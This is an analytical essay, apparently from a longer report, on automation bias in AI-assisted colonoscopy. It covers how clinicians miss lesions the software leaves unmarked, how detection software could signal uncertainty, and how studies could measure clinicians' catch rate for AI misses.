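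Other studies also involved people without medical training. Diagnostic Imaging cites an eye-tracking study as evidence that "readers" may miss areas that detection software leaves unmarked. The study's 47 participants, whose average age was 24, looked for the letter T among Ls. Such experiments can show how prompts affect visual search, but not how often a radiologist or endoscopist would make the same mistake.

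### Rarity as an explanation for omission

People may miss more unmarked cancers even if they do not trust the aid too much. In the experiment with one type of cancer in 2% of images, 3,750 of the 5,000 images had no box, and only 20 of these, about one in 190, contained a cancer. For participants without the aid, the rate was one in 50. The absence of a box was therefore good evidence that an image was normal.

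People miss more targets when targets are rare. Without an aid, Kunar and colleagues' participants missed 0.7% of cancers when half the images contained one and 10.2% when 2% did. They would probably have missed more if only about 0.5% of images had contained a cancer, even if nobody had shown them a box. Participants with the aid took an average of 0.67 seconds to dismiss a normal image without a box, compared with 0.93 seconds for a normal image among those with no aid. Those with the aid may have learned that a longer search was seldom worth the time. But they also viewed five times as many images, so practice could explain some of the difference.

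To tell whether people missed cancers because the cancers were rare or because they relied too much on the software, researchers would need another group to search without the software when only one image in 190 contained a cancer. If that group also missed about a quarter of the cancers, rarity would explain the result, and warning people not to trust the software might do little to prevent missed cancers.

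The same problem could arise in colonoscopy. As detection software improves, endoscopists will encounter fewer visible polyps that it has not marked. They may become less likely to notice one, even if they regard the software only as a backup. This would lower h0, the share of AI misses that clinicians catch.

### Expecting help later

Some mammography software shows its marks only after the reader has searched the image unaided. Readers could search less thoroughly the first time because they know they will get another chance. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 non-experts, who searched artificial breast images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits.

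Participants found far more of the marked targets with the aid than without it (t = 11.67, or about 1.6 standard deviations of the individual differences). The aid made no significant difference to how many unmarked targets they found (t = 0.88, or about 0.12 standard deviations). The confidence interval for unmarked targets extends to about 0.4 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss but probably not a large one.

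Du-Crow and colleagues nevertheless suggest that having the aid available may influence the first search. This is possible, because people can search less thoroughly without missing measurably more. But the detection result alone is not evidence that expecting help makes people miss unmarked targets.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports fewer misses overall when participants searched first and saw the marks afterwards than when the marks appeared with the image. Searching first had a small drawback, since participants missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the marks appeared immediately. The authors take the overall improvement as evidence against the worry that expecting help weakens the first search. However, they compared two ways of using the aid, so the first search could have been less thorough than a search with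 no aid and still have produced a better final result than immediate marks.

### Experience and the effort of checking

In the CADx experiment, wrong advice reduced experts' odds of a correct diagnosis by 55% and non-experts' by 37%. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that experts were more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis of adenoma because they considered it safer to remove a harmless polyp than to leave a dangerous one. If so, the experts were being cautious rather than too trusting of the AI, but their patients would have more unnecessary removals.

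Experience also affects what clinicians think of the software more clearly than how well they use it. In the London experiment, consultants found the prompts less useful than the other participants did, and more of a hindrance than the doctors in training did. The three professional groups did not differ significantly in how often they judged the marked object correctly. Scepticism about AI is not a reliable sign that someone will catch its mistakes, although with only 21 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

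Training may reduce how often clinicians ask the AI for advice. In *Optical Biopsy of Dysplasia in Barrett’s Oesophagus Assisted by Artificial Intelligence*, gastroenterologists examined images of the gullet and could request the AI's opinion on each one. They requested it for 90% of images before training in how to interpret them, 58% immediately afterwards and 76% at a later follow-up. The later rise suggests that this reduction partly faded.

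How hard it is to check a prompt may matter as much as experience. In one of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, participants knew exactly which cancer to look for and cancers were rare, and a false box increased false calls only slightly, from 2.0% to 2.8%. In another, participants had to consider several kinds of mass, and a false box increased false calls from 32.2% to 47.0%. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to trust the box than to compare each suspicious spot with several remembered examples. The comparison between the experiments is imperfect because different people took part in each.

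Endoscopists can often make a prompt easier to judge by cleaning or stretching the lining. In the London experiment, they said they would wash the area in 88% of the clips showing bubbles or mucus and inflate the bowel in 60% of those showing wrinkled lining. These actions should prevent many errors of commission, but each takes time. An endoscopist who sees about 19 false prompts in an examination will have to dismiss most of them after a quick look. One nurse in the experiment worried that having to disprove the AI's suggestions would add a lot of time.

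### What carries over to a live examination

Showing AI prompts only after an unaided search is much less practical in colonoscopy than in mammography, even if it reduces misses. A mammogram stays on the screen, so the reader can search it, look at the AI's marks and search again. In colonoscopy, new lining keeps coming into view as the endoscopist withdraws the tube, and returning to an earlier section means advancing the tube again and finding the same place.

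Correct prompts were also more common in the London experiment, where six of the 14 prompts marked a polyp, than in the examinations recorded by Luo and colleagues, where roughly one prompt episode in 15 did. If rarity makes people more likely to dismiss a real target, endoscopists could dismiss more than 14% of correctly marked polyps in practice. Many live prompts also disappear within a fraction of a second, whereas the circles planted in the experiment followed the marked object consistently. But endoscopists can inspect a spot more closely in a live examination, and participants said they would do so in about 90% of the clips containing a subtle polyp. The dismissal rate in practice could therefore be higher or lower than 14%.

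The AI missed lesions much more often in the mammography experiments than it should in colonoscopy. Kunar and colleagues left 40% of cancers outside a box, whereas a recent version of GI Genius fails to mark about 12% of lesions, judging by the FDA's figures. Participants who often saw the aid fail had good reason to keep searching for themselves. Endoscopists who rarely see it fail may become less careful, in which case these experiments would underestimate omission. But endoscopists have far more training, and a missed lesion can harm a patient, so they may search more carefully than volunteers in a laboratory.

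More realistic tests with clinicians are possible. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed radiologists 180 chest X-rays with boxes set to 80% sensitivity and specificity. Of these images, 120 were abnormal, so about 24 abnormalities would have had no correct box. Only three radiologists took part, which is too few to estimate how often radiologists in general make errors of omission.

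Endoscopists also have little opportunity to learn from missed polyps. If they accept a false prompt and remove normal tissue, the laboratory report can reveal the mistake within days, but they will usually never find out about a polyp that both they and the software overlooked. A long series of apparently clear examinations may then increase their trust in the software.

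## How a live assistant can signal uncertainty

Endoscopists get so little feedback about missed lesions that they have to judge the software's reliability from what it displays. A detection box gives them little information, because it looks the same whatever the underlying score. The CADx function of GI Genius shows slightly more, labelling each detected polyp "adenoma", "non-adenoma" or "no prediction".

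### When the software gives no answer

Biffi, Salvagnini and colleagues (2022) explain in *A novel AI device for real-time optical characterization of colorectal polyps* how the device chooses a label. One neural network scores the polyp in each frame from 0 (non-adenoma) to 1 (adenoma), and another rates how clearly the frame shows the polyp. The screen reads "analysing" until the device has collected enough frames. The device then ignores unclear frames and counts a frame towards a diagnosis only if its score is far enough from 0.5. If most of the clear frames support the same diagnosis, that label appears. Otherwise the device abstains and shows "no prediction".

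Suppose a frame counts only if it scores below 0.4 or above 0.6 (the margins are invented). Of 30 clear frames, 14 score above 0.6, which supports adenoma, six score below 0.4 and ten fall in between. Adenoma has the most support but not a majority of the 30 frames, so the system abstains.

How often the software gives no answer varies a great deal. When Biffi and colleagues ran it on recordings of 513 polyps, it gave no answer for 6.2% of them in white light and 28.1% in the blue light that endoscopists use to bring out surface patterns. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* reports no prediction for 89 of 480 polyps of 5 mm or less (18.5%) in routine practice at a hospital in Como, Italy. In a comparison reported by MDedge, GI Genius failed to give an answer for only six of 325 polyps of that size in the last part of the bowel, and the rival CAD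 EYE system gave one for all of them.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers count undetermined polyps, because the label can change while the endoscopist watches. Biffi and colleagues counted a polyp as undetermined only if no answer ever appeared, whereas the Como team recorded the most consistent label over at least 30 seconds. The Como team also left out tiny rectal polyps that were obviously harmless, which would probably have been easy for the software to classify.

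In the Como study, polyps that the software marked "no prediction" were less likely to be adenomas than those it labelled. The study's percentages imply that the software abstained on 57 of the 162 non-adenomas with a laboratory result (35%), but on only 29 of the 298 adenomas (10%). About a third of the polyps it abstained on were therefore adenomas, compared with 72% of those it labelled. A third is still far too many for an endoscopist to treat "no prediction" as a reason to leave a polyp in place. The option to abstain also did not eliminate dangerous errors, since eight of the 48 polyps labelled "non-adenoma" were adenomas.

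The Como endoscopists diagnosed all 480 polyps, 392 of them with high confidence. They were unsure about the other 88, almost the same number as the software abstained on, but the totals do not show whether these were the same polyps. The study suggests that abstaining helps by quickly identifying polyps that the software diagnoses less reliably. This is plausible, and in the video experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, endoscopists followed advice less often when they thought the AI was unsure. But the Como endoscopists removed nearly every polyp whatever the label, so a "no prediction" label could have changed hardly any of those decisions.

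### What a score means and where to set the threshold

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of all the patches that a calibrated detector scores at 0.6, 60% are lesions. Neural networks do not automatically produce calibrated scores, so developers have to check the scores against known cases and adjust them.

Calibrated scores make it possible to work out how many lesions a threshold would miss and how many false alarms it would raise. Suppose a detector finds 910 suspicious patches in a set of examinations. It scores 120 of them at 0.90, 50 at 0.60, 100 at 0.30 and 640 at 0.05. If the scores are calibrated, these groups contain 108, 30, 30 and 32 lesions, or 200 in total.

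| Lowest score that gets a box | Lesions marked | Lesions left unmarked | False prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 108 | 92 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 138 | 62 | 32 |
| 0.30 | 168 | 32 | 102 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0 | 710 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.30 marks 30 more lesions and adds 70 false prompts, or about 2.3 for each extra lesion. Lowering it further to 0.05 adds 19 false prompts for each extra lesion. In general, marking patches with a calibrated score of s adds (1 − s)/s false prompts per lesion.

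Nineteen false prompts per extra lesion probably do more harm by reducing endoscopists' trust than by distracting them, since a false prompt that attracts the gaze typically holds it for about a second. At a threshold of 0.60, 81% of the boxes in this example mark a lesion. At 0.05 only 22% do, and endoscopists may start to dismiss correct boxes along with false ones. The benefit is also smaller than the number of extra lesions in the table, because the endoscopist would have found some of them without a box.

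A calibrated score can still be useless. If the detector gave all 910 patches a score of 0.22, it would be calibrated, since 200 of them are lesions, but the score would not help anyone tell lesions from harmless patches. Calibration can also fail when the software moves from test videos to routine work. A score of 0.60 means three lesions for every two harmless patches. If routine examinations contain five times as many harmless lookalikes for each lesion, the ratio becomes three to ten, and patches that score 0.60 should instead score 0.23.

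*TRUE-Colon* (2026), a study of polyp detectors on recorded data, points out that standard accuracy measures do not capture false alerts in stretches of video without a lesion, which is a reason to test detectors on whole examinations. The study also measures how many frames pass between a lesion's appearance and the first correct alert. A higher alert threshold can lengthen that delay and leave more lesions unmarked.

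A method called conformal prediction can set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate. Suppose a developer wants the software to leave no more than 10% of lesions unmarked. They take 99 lesions not used in training, each from a different patient, and rank them by score. If they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, a new lesion has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the method to the opposite error, in which software marks areas it should not.

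The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those used to set the threshold, and it applies to the average error rate across all lesions. Suppose 90% of lesions are ordinary adenomas and 10% are sessile serrated lesions. Software that left 5% of the adenomas and 55% of the serrated lesions unmarked would still meet the 10% target. Developers would need to set and report a separate error rate for each type of lesion.

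### Lesions without a box

Even a perfectly calibrated score describes only the tissue inside its box. An endoscopist who sees "60%" next to a fold learns how seriously to take that fold, which could reduce errors of commission and prevent some wrong dismissals. But errors of omission happen where there is no box, so there is no score to read.

At a threshold of 0.60, the detector in the example leaves 62 lesions unmarked. Showing fainter boxes for scores of 0.30 would mark 30 of them, but this amounts to lowering the threshold and adds 70 false prompts. A real detector will also score some unusual lesions close to zero, and clinicians could not distinguish those from healthy lining using any display of scores.

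A signal can therefore help with unmarked lesions only if it describes the whole view or the software's general weaknesses, or leads clinicians to search more themselves. The table compares the main options on this point.

| Signal | Could it help with unmarked lesions? | What researchers have tested | Cost to attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding brief boxes | No, and it may leave more lesions unmarked | How long false boxes last and hold the gaze | Lower than now |
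| Graded boxes or wording | Only by marking weaker candidates too | Mammogram readers and untrained volunteers | Higher if it adds boxes |
| Sound | Not by itself | Endoscopists, but not as a sign of uncertainty | Interrupts, but leaves the picture clear |
| Prompts after a first search | Possibly | Untrained volunteers with mammograms | A second look at each image |
| "No prediction" | No | Endoscopists in routine practice | Small, as they are already inspecting the polyp |
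| Warning of a poor or unfamiliar view | Yes | Mostly images and video | Depends on how often it appears |
| Stating weak spots in advance | Yes, if it changes the search | General warnings, with untrained volunteers | None during the examination |

### Waiting before a box appears

The simplest change is to show a box only after the software has detected the same object for a minimum time. In the recordings that Holzwanger and colleagues timed, 92% of false boxes lasted less than half a second, so a half-second wait would have hidden them. Luo and colleagues argue that developers should consider how much attention each prompt takes as well as the number of prompts, because two systems with the same false-positive rate could distract endoscopists to different degrees.

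Waiting before showing a box has drawbacks, however. The software cannot predict how long a detection will last, so a false box that would have lasted 0.6 seconds would still flash up for the last tenth of a second, and even a flash that short can hold a viewer's gaze. A half-second wait would also use up more than a third of the 1.27-second lead that the FDA's review found the software had over the average endoscopist. Some real polyps would never get a box, because the software detects them only in brief bursts. Developers could count these polyps by replaying recorded examinations with different waiting times.

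A longer wait would also let clinicians look for themselves first. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested this with untrained volunteers searching mammograms. Participants missed 21% of cancers when they searched before seeing the software's marks and 29% when the marks appeared with the image.

The improvement came from images in which the mark was in the wrong place. There was no significant difference for cancers in unmarked images, the closest equivalent to a polyp without a box. Participants spent 1.25 seconds on the first look and 0.52 seconds on the second, so they probably did not search the whole image again.

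Letting participants choose whether to see the marks worked less well. They chose to see them for only 34% of images. They made fewer false alarms than when the marks appeared automatically (17% versus 30%) but missed more cancers (32% versus 26%).

In colonoscopy, delaying the box by a second or more would give the endoscopist a chance to notice the polyp first. It would also hide most false prompts, since the median false prompt in the live recordings lasted about a quarter of a second. But a polyp at the edge of the picture may go out of view during the delay. The mammogram experiments used still images, so they can't show whether the delay would be worth that risk.

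### Softer boxes, softer words and sounds

A box could show the score through its colour, thickness or size. In the mammography study *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, larger marks on normal images were associated with more recalls, which suggests that readers respond to such differences. If the larger marks caused the additional recalls, a graded mark can mislead people as effectively as it informs them, and its usefulness depends on whether the grades are calibrated.

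Clinicians preferred wide blue circles when Van Berkel and colleagues compared seven visual markers for polyps, according to *Toward a Human-Centered AI-Assisted Colonoscopy System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the Australian team. This is useful for designing a readable display, but people do not necessarily perform best with the marker they prefer.

Cautious wording may even do harm. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the box with a written message beside the mammogram. They ran four experiments with 36 to 39 volunteers each, using either definite messages ("Cancer Present") or tentative ones ("Cancer Likely"). In two experiments, messages appeared only as alerts. In the other two, every image had a message, and those without an alert were marked "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

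Participants missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only as an alert. They still relied too much on the software even though no box covered the image or drew their gaze to one spot, so removing the box does not eliminate automation bias.

The experiments are weak evidence against honest signals of uncertainty, because both messages exaggerated the chance of cancer, "Cancer Present" more than "Cancer Likely". Each set of 300 images contained 30 cancers. The alert appeared with 20 of these and with 90 normal images, so it was right only 18% of the time. The researchers also did not tell participants how accurate the alert was. A definite message may have made people readier to answer "yes", which reduces misses without improving the search. A fairer test would compare these messages with one that gives the true figure.

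The result does give a reason to avoid reassuring messages. An explicit "no lesion" signal in colonoscopy would be worse still, because it would be on the screen for most of the withdrawal and would be wrong when the endoscopist most needed to keep looking.

Sound can alert endoscopists without covering the lining. Chen and colleagues say that EndoBRAIN's designers chose its alert sound and yellow corners for this reason. However, the endoscopist then has to find the suspicious spot, which might encourage a wider search or take longer than checking an area marked with a box. Different tones could in principle convey different levels of confidence, but endoscopists would have to learn them and tell them apart from the other sounds in the room.

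### Warnings about the view

The software could warn clinicians when it cannot assess the current picture, so that they do not mistake the absence of a detection box for a normal finding. GI Genius already has part of this capability. Its CADx function rates how clearly each frame shows a polyp and uses the rating to discard poor frames, but does not display it. A detection system could rate every frame for blur, stool or fluid and show a warning when several seconds of withdrawal were too poor to assess.

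Such a warning would be most useful in conditions where the software performs worse than a person. Chen and colleagues' interviewees thought this happened with stool, water and poor lighting, and the paper recommends research on assistance that takes the conditions into account. An endoscopist who knew that the software was performing poorly could search that stretch more carefully, wash it or go back over it. In earlier trials, endoscopists sometimes changed how they moved the scope in response to similar signals from speed dials and stomach maps.

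An unfamiliar picture is harder to detect than a blurred one, because it may be sharp and the software may give a high confidence score to a wrong answer. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) proposes checking whether different models agree on a polyp's outline. Disagreement can reveal a problem during an examination, before anyone knows the right answer.

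Agreement is less informative, since models trained on similar images can make the same mistakes, as can people and software. Biffi and colleagues found 15 polyps for which the software and all 21 endoscopists gave the same diagnosis but the laboratory gave a different one. The researchers suggest the laboratory may have been wrong about some of them, but agreement does not prove a diagnosis correct.

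*Adaptive Detector-Verifier Framework for Zero-Shot Polyp Detection in Open-World Settings* (2025) describes a detector for degraded images that shows a confidence indicator on each polyp and flags cases that need expert review. It took 78 milliseconds per frame on average, which is much slower than GI Genius but fast enough for a warning about the last few seconds of video.

The paper treats its uncertainty estimates as validated because they correlated with experts' diagnostic confidence (r = 0.68). The positive correlation is odd, since uncertainty should fall as confidence rises, unless one of the scales is reversed. A more serious problem is that agreement with experts doesn't show whether the estimates predict the software's errors. If the estimates are high only for images that experts also find difficult, they will not warn an endoscopist about a lesion that a person could easily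 see but the software cannot detect.

It is not yet known whether these technical methods help patients. Even a warning that predicts the software's errors very well on recorded images may make no difference if endoscopists keep withdrawing the endoscope at the same speed.

### Telling clinicians what the software misses

Manufacturers could also tell endoscopists before the examination which lesions the software handles badly. Biffi and colleagues' software, for example, classifies sessile serrated lesions as "non-adenoma" because there were too few training images to make a reliable third class. A growth correctly labeled "non-adenoma" may therefore still become cancer. An endoscopist who reads the label as "harmless" might leave such a lesion in place, and the software may show no uncertainty.

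The weakness may also depend on location. David Graham, a gastroenterologist in London quoted by MDedge, asked whether CADx systems perform worse in the proximal colon, the part furthest from the rectum, because more sessile serrated lesions are found there. If so, a manufacturer could advise endoscopists to rely less on the label there.

General warnings have had mixed results. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments, each with 40 untrained volunteers searching mammograms for cancers. Before starting, half of each group read about the benefits of the red boxes and half read about the risks.

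In the first experiment, participants received a mild warning that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The warning made no detectable difference to misses or false alarms.

The second experiment used a much stronger warning. It said that the boxes were often incorrect and ended with "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". Half of the images contained a cancer. When a box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers (d = 0.69) and made fewer false alarms (d = 0.72) than the other group. Both groups found about as many cancers inside correct boxes, so the warned group evidently did not manage to ignore the boxes completely.

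The third experiment used the strong warning again, but only 10% of the images contained cancers. The warned group again made fewer false alarms when a box was wrong, but did not miss significantly fewer cancers. Warnings did not clearly reduce misses in images without a box in any of the experiments.

Kunar and Watson conclude that warnings can reduce over-reliance while keeping the benefits of the software. Their experiments support this for errors of commission, but provide little reason to expect a general warning to prevent errors of omission. The evidence for warnings is also weaker than it first appears because there was no neutral group. In the second and third experiments, participants in the comparison group had read that the boxes accurately predicted where the cancer was and that they should use them. That praise may have made them too trusting, which could explain some of the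 difference. This would matter in practice because a sales presentation is more likely to resemble the praise than the warning.

The failure at low prevalence fits the idea that people miss rare targets because they stop searching early, whether or not they trust the software. A more specific statement might work better than "The software sometimes misses polyps." For example, "The software often leaves flat, pale lesions unmarked, so check for them yourself in the right side of the colon" describes what to look for and where. Manufacturers would have to publish detection rates by lesion type to justify such a statement, and researchers would have to test whether it changes what endoscopists find.

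### Whether another signal is worth its cost

Endoscopists already have to watch a moving picture and steer an instrument, and with EndoAdd they also see about 19 false prompts in a typical examination. Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper cites early users who complained of "AI fatigue" from too much information. Adding confidence scores, tones and warnings could worsen this fatigue, and people who learn to ignore an uninformative signal may also ignore a useful one that looks similar. The Wuhan trial found no clear interference between a speed dial and detection boxes, but some designs would need more than two signals.

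Arguably, a signal should appear only if it changes what the endoscopist does. A poor-view warning is worth showing when the endoscopist can still wash the lining or go back, but not when they are already washing it. A percentage beside a box has little value if the endoscopist will inspect every box anyway. "No prediction" is useful at a hospital that leaves harmless polyps in place, because it can mean "remove this one and send it to the laboratory". The same label was much less useful in Como, where endoscopists removed almost everything.

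This standard limits the number of signals but does not guarantee that endoscopists will act on them. They would probably come to ignore a poor-view warning that appeared 20 times in a withdrawal, as happens with other frequent alarms, even if each warning was justified. Developers would have to set its threshold the same way as for a detection box, by weighing the extra lesions that endoscopists find against the interruptions.

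## Testing whether clinicians catch what the AI misses

A warning or a better-designed box is useful only if it helps endoscopists find more of the lesions the software does not mark. None of the colonoscopy trials described so far measured that directly, and ADR cannot substitute for that measurement.

Suppose patients have an average of 0.5 adenomas visible on screen per examination, and the software leaves 5% of them unmarked. That averages one unmarked adenoma in every 40 examinations. If endoscopists' catch rate for these lesions (h0 in the formula for the share found) fell from 70% to 55%, they would miss one more adenoma in about every 267 examinations. ADR would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points. With a starting ADR of 30%, a trial would need more than 230,000 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The VA study, with 334,000 examinations in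 total, was too small, and a slight change in the patients' average age could hide the effect.

### How many examinations a direct test needs

Measuring the catch rate itself takes far fewer. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin w, with 95% confidence, a study needs this many lesions:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

The number is largest when p is 0.5. With a margin of 10 percentage points, it comes to 96 unmarked adenomas, or about 3,800 examinations.

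Comparing two groups takes more. For an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 70% from one of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of lesions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 160

That means 6,400 examinations per group. These totals depend heavily on how often the software fails. Luo and colleagues list published sensitivities from 85.0% for CAD EYE to 99.4% for Deep-GI and 99.7% for GI Genius, but these figures come from studies with different counting rules.

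| Share of adenomas unmarked | Examinations per unmarked adenoma | Examinations to estimate the catch rate within 10 points | Examinations per group to tell 70% from 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13 | 1,300 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 40 | 3,800 | 6,400 |
| 0.6% | 333 | 32,000 | 53,000 |

Even a direct test of whether clinicians catch what the AI misses becomes harder as the software improves, because there are fewer misses to test them on. Luo and colleagues' live recordings contained no AI misses.

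The totals also assume that every lesion is an independent test, but results from the same endoscopist are related because some endoscopists search better than others. If a trial assigns endoscopists to groups, the usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of lesions per endoscopist and ρ is how similar each endoscopist's results are across lesions. With ten lesions per endoscopist and a ρ of 0.1 (an invented but plausible value), the required sample rises from 6,400 examinations to about 12,200. Having each endoscopist work both with and without the software usually reduces this problem.

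### Deciding what counts as an AI miss

An endoscopist who notices an unmarked polyp will usually move closer, and the clearer view may then prompt the AI to draw a box around it. Researchers who record only whether a box ever appeared would count the polyp as marked, even though the endoscopist noticed it first.

The opposite error occurs if a polyp is classed as unmarked whenever the endoscopist reacts before a box appears. A polyp that the endoscopist spots after one second would count as an AI miss, even if the software was about to mark it. The same polyp would have counted as marked if the endoscopist had been slower, so quick finds would inflate the catch rate.

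Recorded video avoids both errors because the camera moves the same way no matter who is watching. Live tests can avoid them only by using a stricter definition, such as counting only polyps that never get a box, even in close-up, which leaves fewer lesions to study.

| Design | Lesions tested | How missed lesions come to light | Burden on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips | Real AI misses | Experts identify them in advance | None |
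| Simulator | Planted polyps | Researchers know where they are | None |
| Withheld prompts | Polyps the AI detected | A second observer sees the hidden box | Small risk of losing sight of a polyp |
| Silent logs | Real AI misses | Mostly they do not | None if the software stays on |
| Tandem examination | Real AI misses | The second examination finds some | A longer procedure |
| AI-off sessions | Any lesion | Only with a log or second examination | No help from the software |

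### Video clips and simulators

Researchers could run the software on stored recordings and select clips of polyps that it never marks. They would need to mix these with clips showing correct boxes, false boxes and normal lining, so that the software seemed to be working as usual. Endoscopists would watch all the clips twice, some weeks apart, once with the software on and once with it off, with half starting in each condition. The clips of unmarked polyps would look identical both times, so if endoscopists found fewer of these polyps when they believed the software was helping, that would be good evidence of omission errors from automation bias.

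Twenty endoscopists viewing the same 30 unmarked polyps would make 600 decisions in each condition. Getting that many from live practice would take 24,000 examinations. The 600 decisions would provide less information than 600 independent tests, because they involve only 30 polyps and 20 people, but no other design produces so many decisions at so little cost.

An eye-tracker would show whether people had looked at the polyps they missed. Unlike the lesions in Luo and colleagues' study, unmarked polyps have no box to define what counts as looking at them, so experts would have to outline them frame by frame.

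The main weakness is that test clips contain too many polyps. Luo and colleagues' clips showed a lesion about every 49 seconds, compared with about every five minutes of withdrawal in the live examinations. This matters because people search differently when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not consistently change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average is probably too high, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

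A test with many polyps would therefore make endoscopists more willing to say "polyp", so it would overstate how many they usually catch. Including longer stretches of normal lining would help. Counting false calls would also help distinguish better searching from a greater willingness to say "polyp". The test should withhold the answers until the end, because Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each image whether they were right made the shift larger, and endoscopists get no such feedback at work.

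Choosing the clips introduces another bias. An AI miss can be identified in a stored recording only if somebody noticed the polyp, so the polyps that are hardest to see never enter the collection. Recordings from tandem studies would supply some of these, because the second examination finds polyps that everyone overlooked in the first.

A simulator would let endoscopists steer the endoscope themselves, which they can't do when watching clips. They would guide a real or virtual endoscope through a model colon, and researchers would randomly choose which planted polyps got a box, so that the unmarked polyps were as hard to see, on average, as the marked ones. The simulator could also record how much of the lining each person exposed, which would show whether they steer less carefully with the software on. The results may not carry over to real procedures, because a model colon lacks much of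 the mess and movement that make real polyps hard to see, and participants know that missing a polyp won't harm a patient.

### Withholding some correct prompts

A live version of the test would hide a small random share of prompts from the endoscopist. A second clinician would see every prompt on a separate screen. If a suspected lesion was about to leave the picture and the endoscopist had not reacted, the second clinician would point it out.

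If the software withheld its prompt for one in ten of the adenomas it detected, the study would yield one test lesion in about every 21 examinations and reach 96 lesions after roughly 2,000. Because the software cannot distinguish its correct prompts from its false ones, it would also have to withhold a tenth of the false ones.

A low catch rate alone does not show reliance on the software. For comparison, the same endoscopists should also work with every prompt hidden, knowing that the software is off, while the observer continues to watch.

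These are all lesions the software can detect, and the experiment by Troya and colleagues suggested that lesions that are easy for software to detect are often easy for people too. The catch rate on hidden prompts is therefore probably higher than on real AI misses. The observer's presence may raise it further. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people who know someone is watching change how readily they report a target, to avoid mistakes. An observer who speaks too soon will lower the catch rate, because some lesions the clinician would have found later will be counted as misses.

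When the study deliberately hides a correct prompt, the patient still receives an ordinary unaided inspection of that spot, backed up by a second clinician. This reduces the ethical concern, but an endoscopist who relies on the software may inspect the spot less carefully than one who knows it is off, which is the harm the study is meant to detect. Patients would need to know about this risk before agreeing to take part. The observer would need enough skill to judge the hidden prompts, and the team should stop the study if endoscopists often fail to find the lesion again.

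### Logs, second examinations and days without AI

Hospitals could log every box the AI displays and compare the log with the polyps removed, without hiding any boxes from endoscopists. This comparison would show how many adenomas endoscopists found without a box, but not how many unmarked adenomas they missed, so hospitals could not use it to calculate a catch rate.

A randomised trial could avoid this problem. The software would display its boxes as usual for one group of patients and run silently for the other. Both groups should have about the same number of adenomas that the software cannot detect, even though nobody knows that number. If endoscopists remove fewer of these adenomas when the boxes are on, they must be exposing or noticing fewer of them. At the rates assumed above, a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 55% would lower the number found from 17.5 to 13.75 per 1,000 examinations.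 Detecting that fall would take about 17,400 examinations in each group, nearly three times as many as when the total is known. The trial would be large but feasible for a hospital network, and patients would need no extra procedure.

The timing of boxes could also be misleading here. If endoscopists react more slowly with the software on, more polyps will get a box before the endoscopist reacts, so fewer will count as found without a box, even though nobody has missed anything. Counting only polyps that never get a box solves this but requires a larger trial.

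Experts could also search the recordings for lesions that both the endoscopist and the software missed. Each reviewer would need about 440 hours to watch 3,800 seven-minute withdrawals at normal speed, and would still overlook some lesions. The reviewers could not send the lesions they found to a laboratory, so they would not know which were adenomas. The hospital would also have to decide in advance when to call a patient back, as it would when silent software detects a polyp that the endoscopist leaves behind.

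Tandem colonoscopy, in which each patient is examined twice, does supply tissue. Researchers would replay video of the first examination to see whether each adenoma found in the second had been visible without an AI box around it. The Spanish PolyDeep trial found 445 adenomas in 240 patients. If its software had left 5% unmarked, the trial would have provided only about 22 test lesions, and reaching 96 would have taken more than 1,000 patients. It is hard to justify putting that many people through more discomfort and time under sedation just to test the doctor. Lesions missed both times would still make the catch rate look too high, though it would help to have a different endoscopist do the second examination without knowing what the first one found.

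Scheduled sessions with the software off test how well endoscopists detect lesions unaided, as Budzyń and colleagues did, but they don't show what endoscopists overlook while it is on. The sessions would be more informative if the software recorded its detections without displaying them, because researchers could then compare the same kinds of lesion on days with and without prompts. Barkun and colleagues recommend that early-career endoscopists practise both with and without CADe to learn when to rely on their own judgement. Patients on AI-off days lose any benefit the software brings, so hospitals should hold only as many of these sessions as they need. They should also choose the dates at random.

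### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have tested security screeners during ordinary work for decades. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

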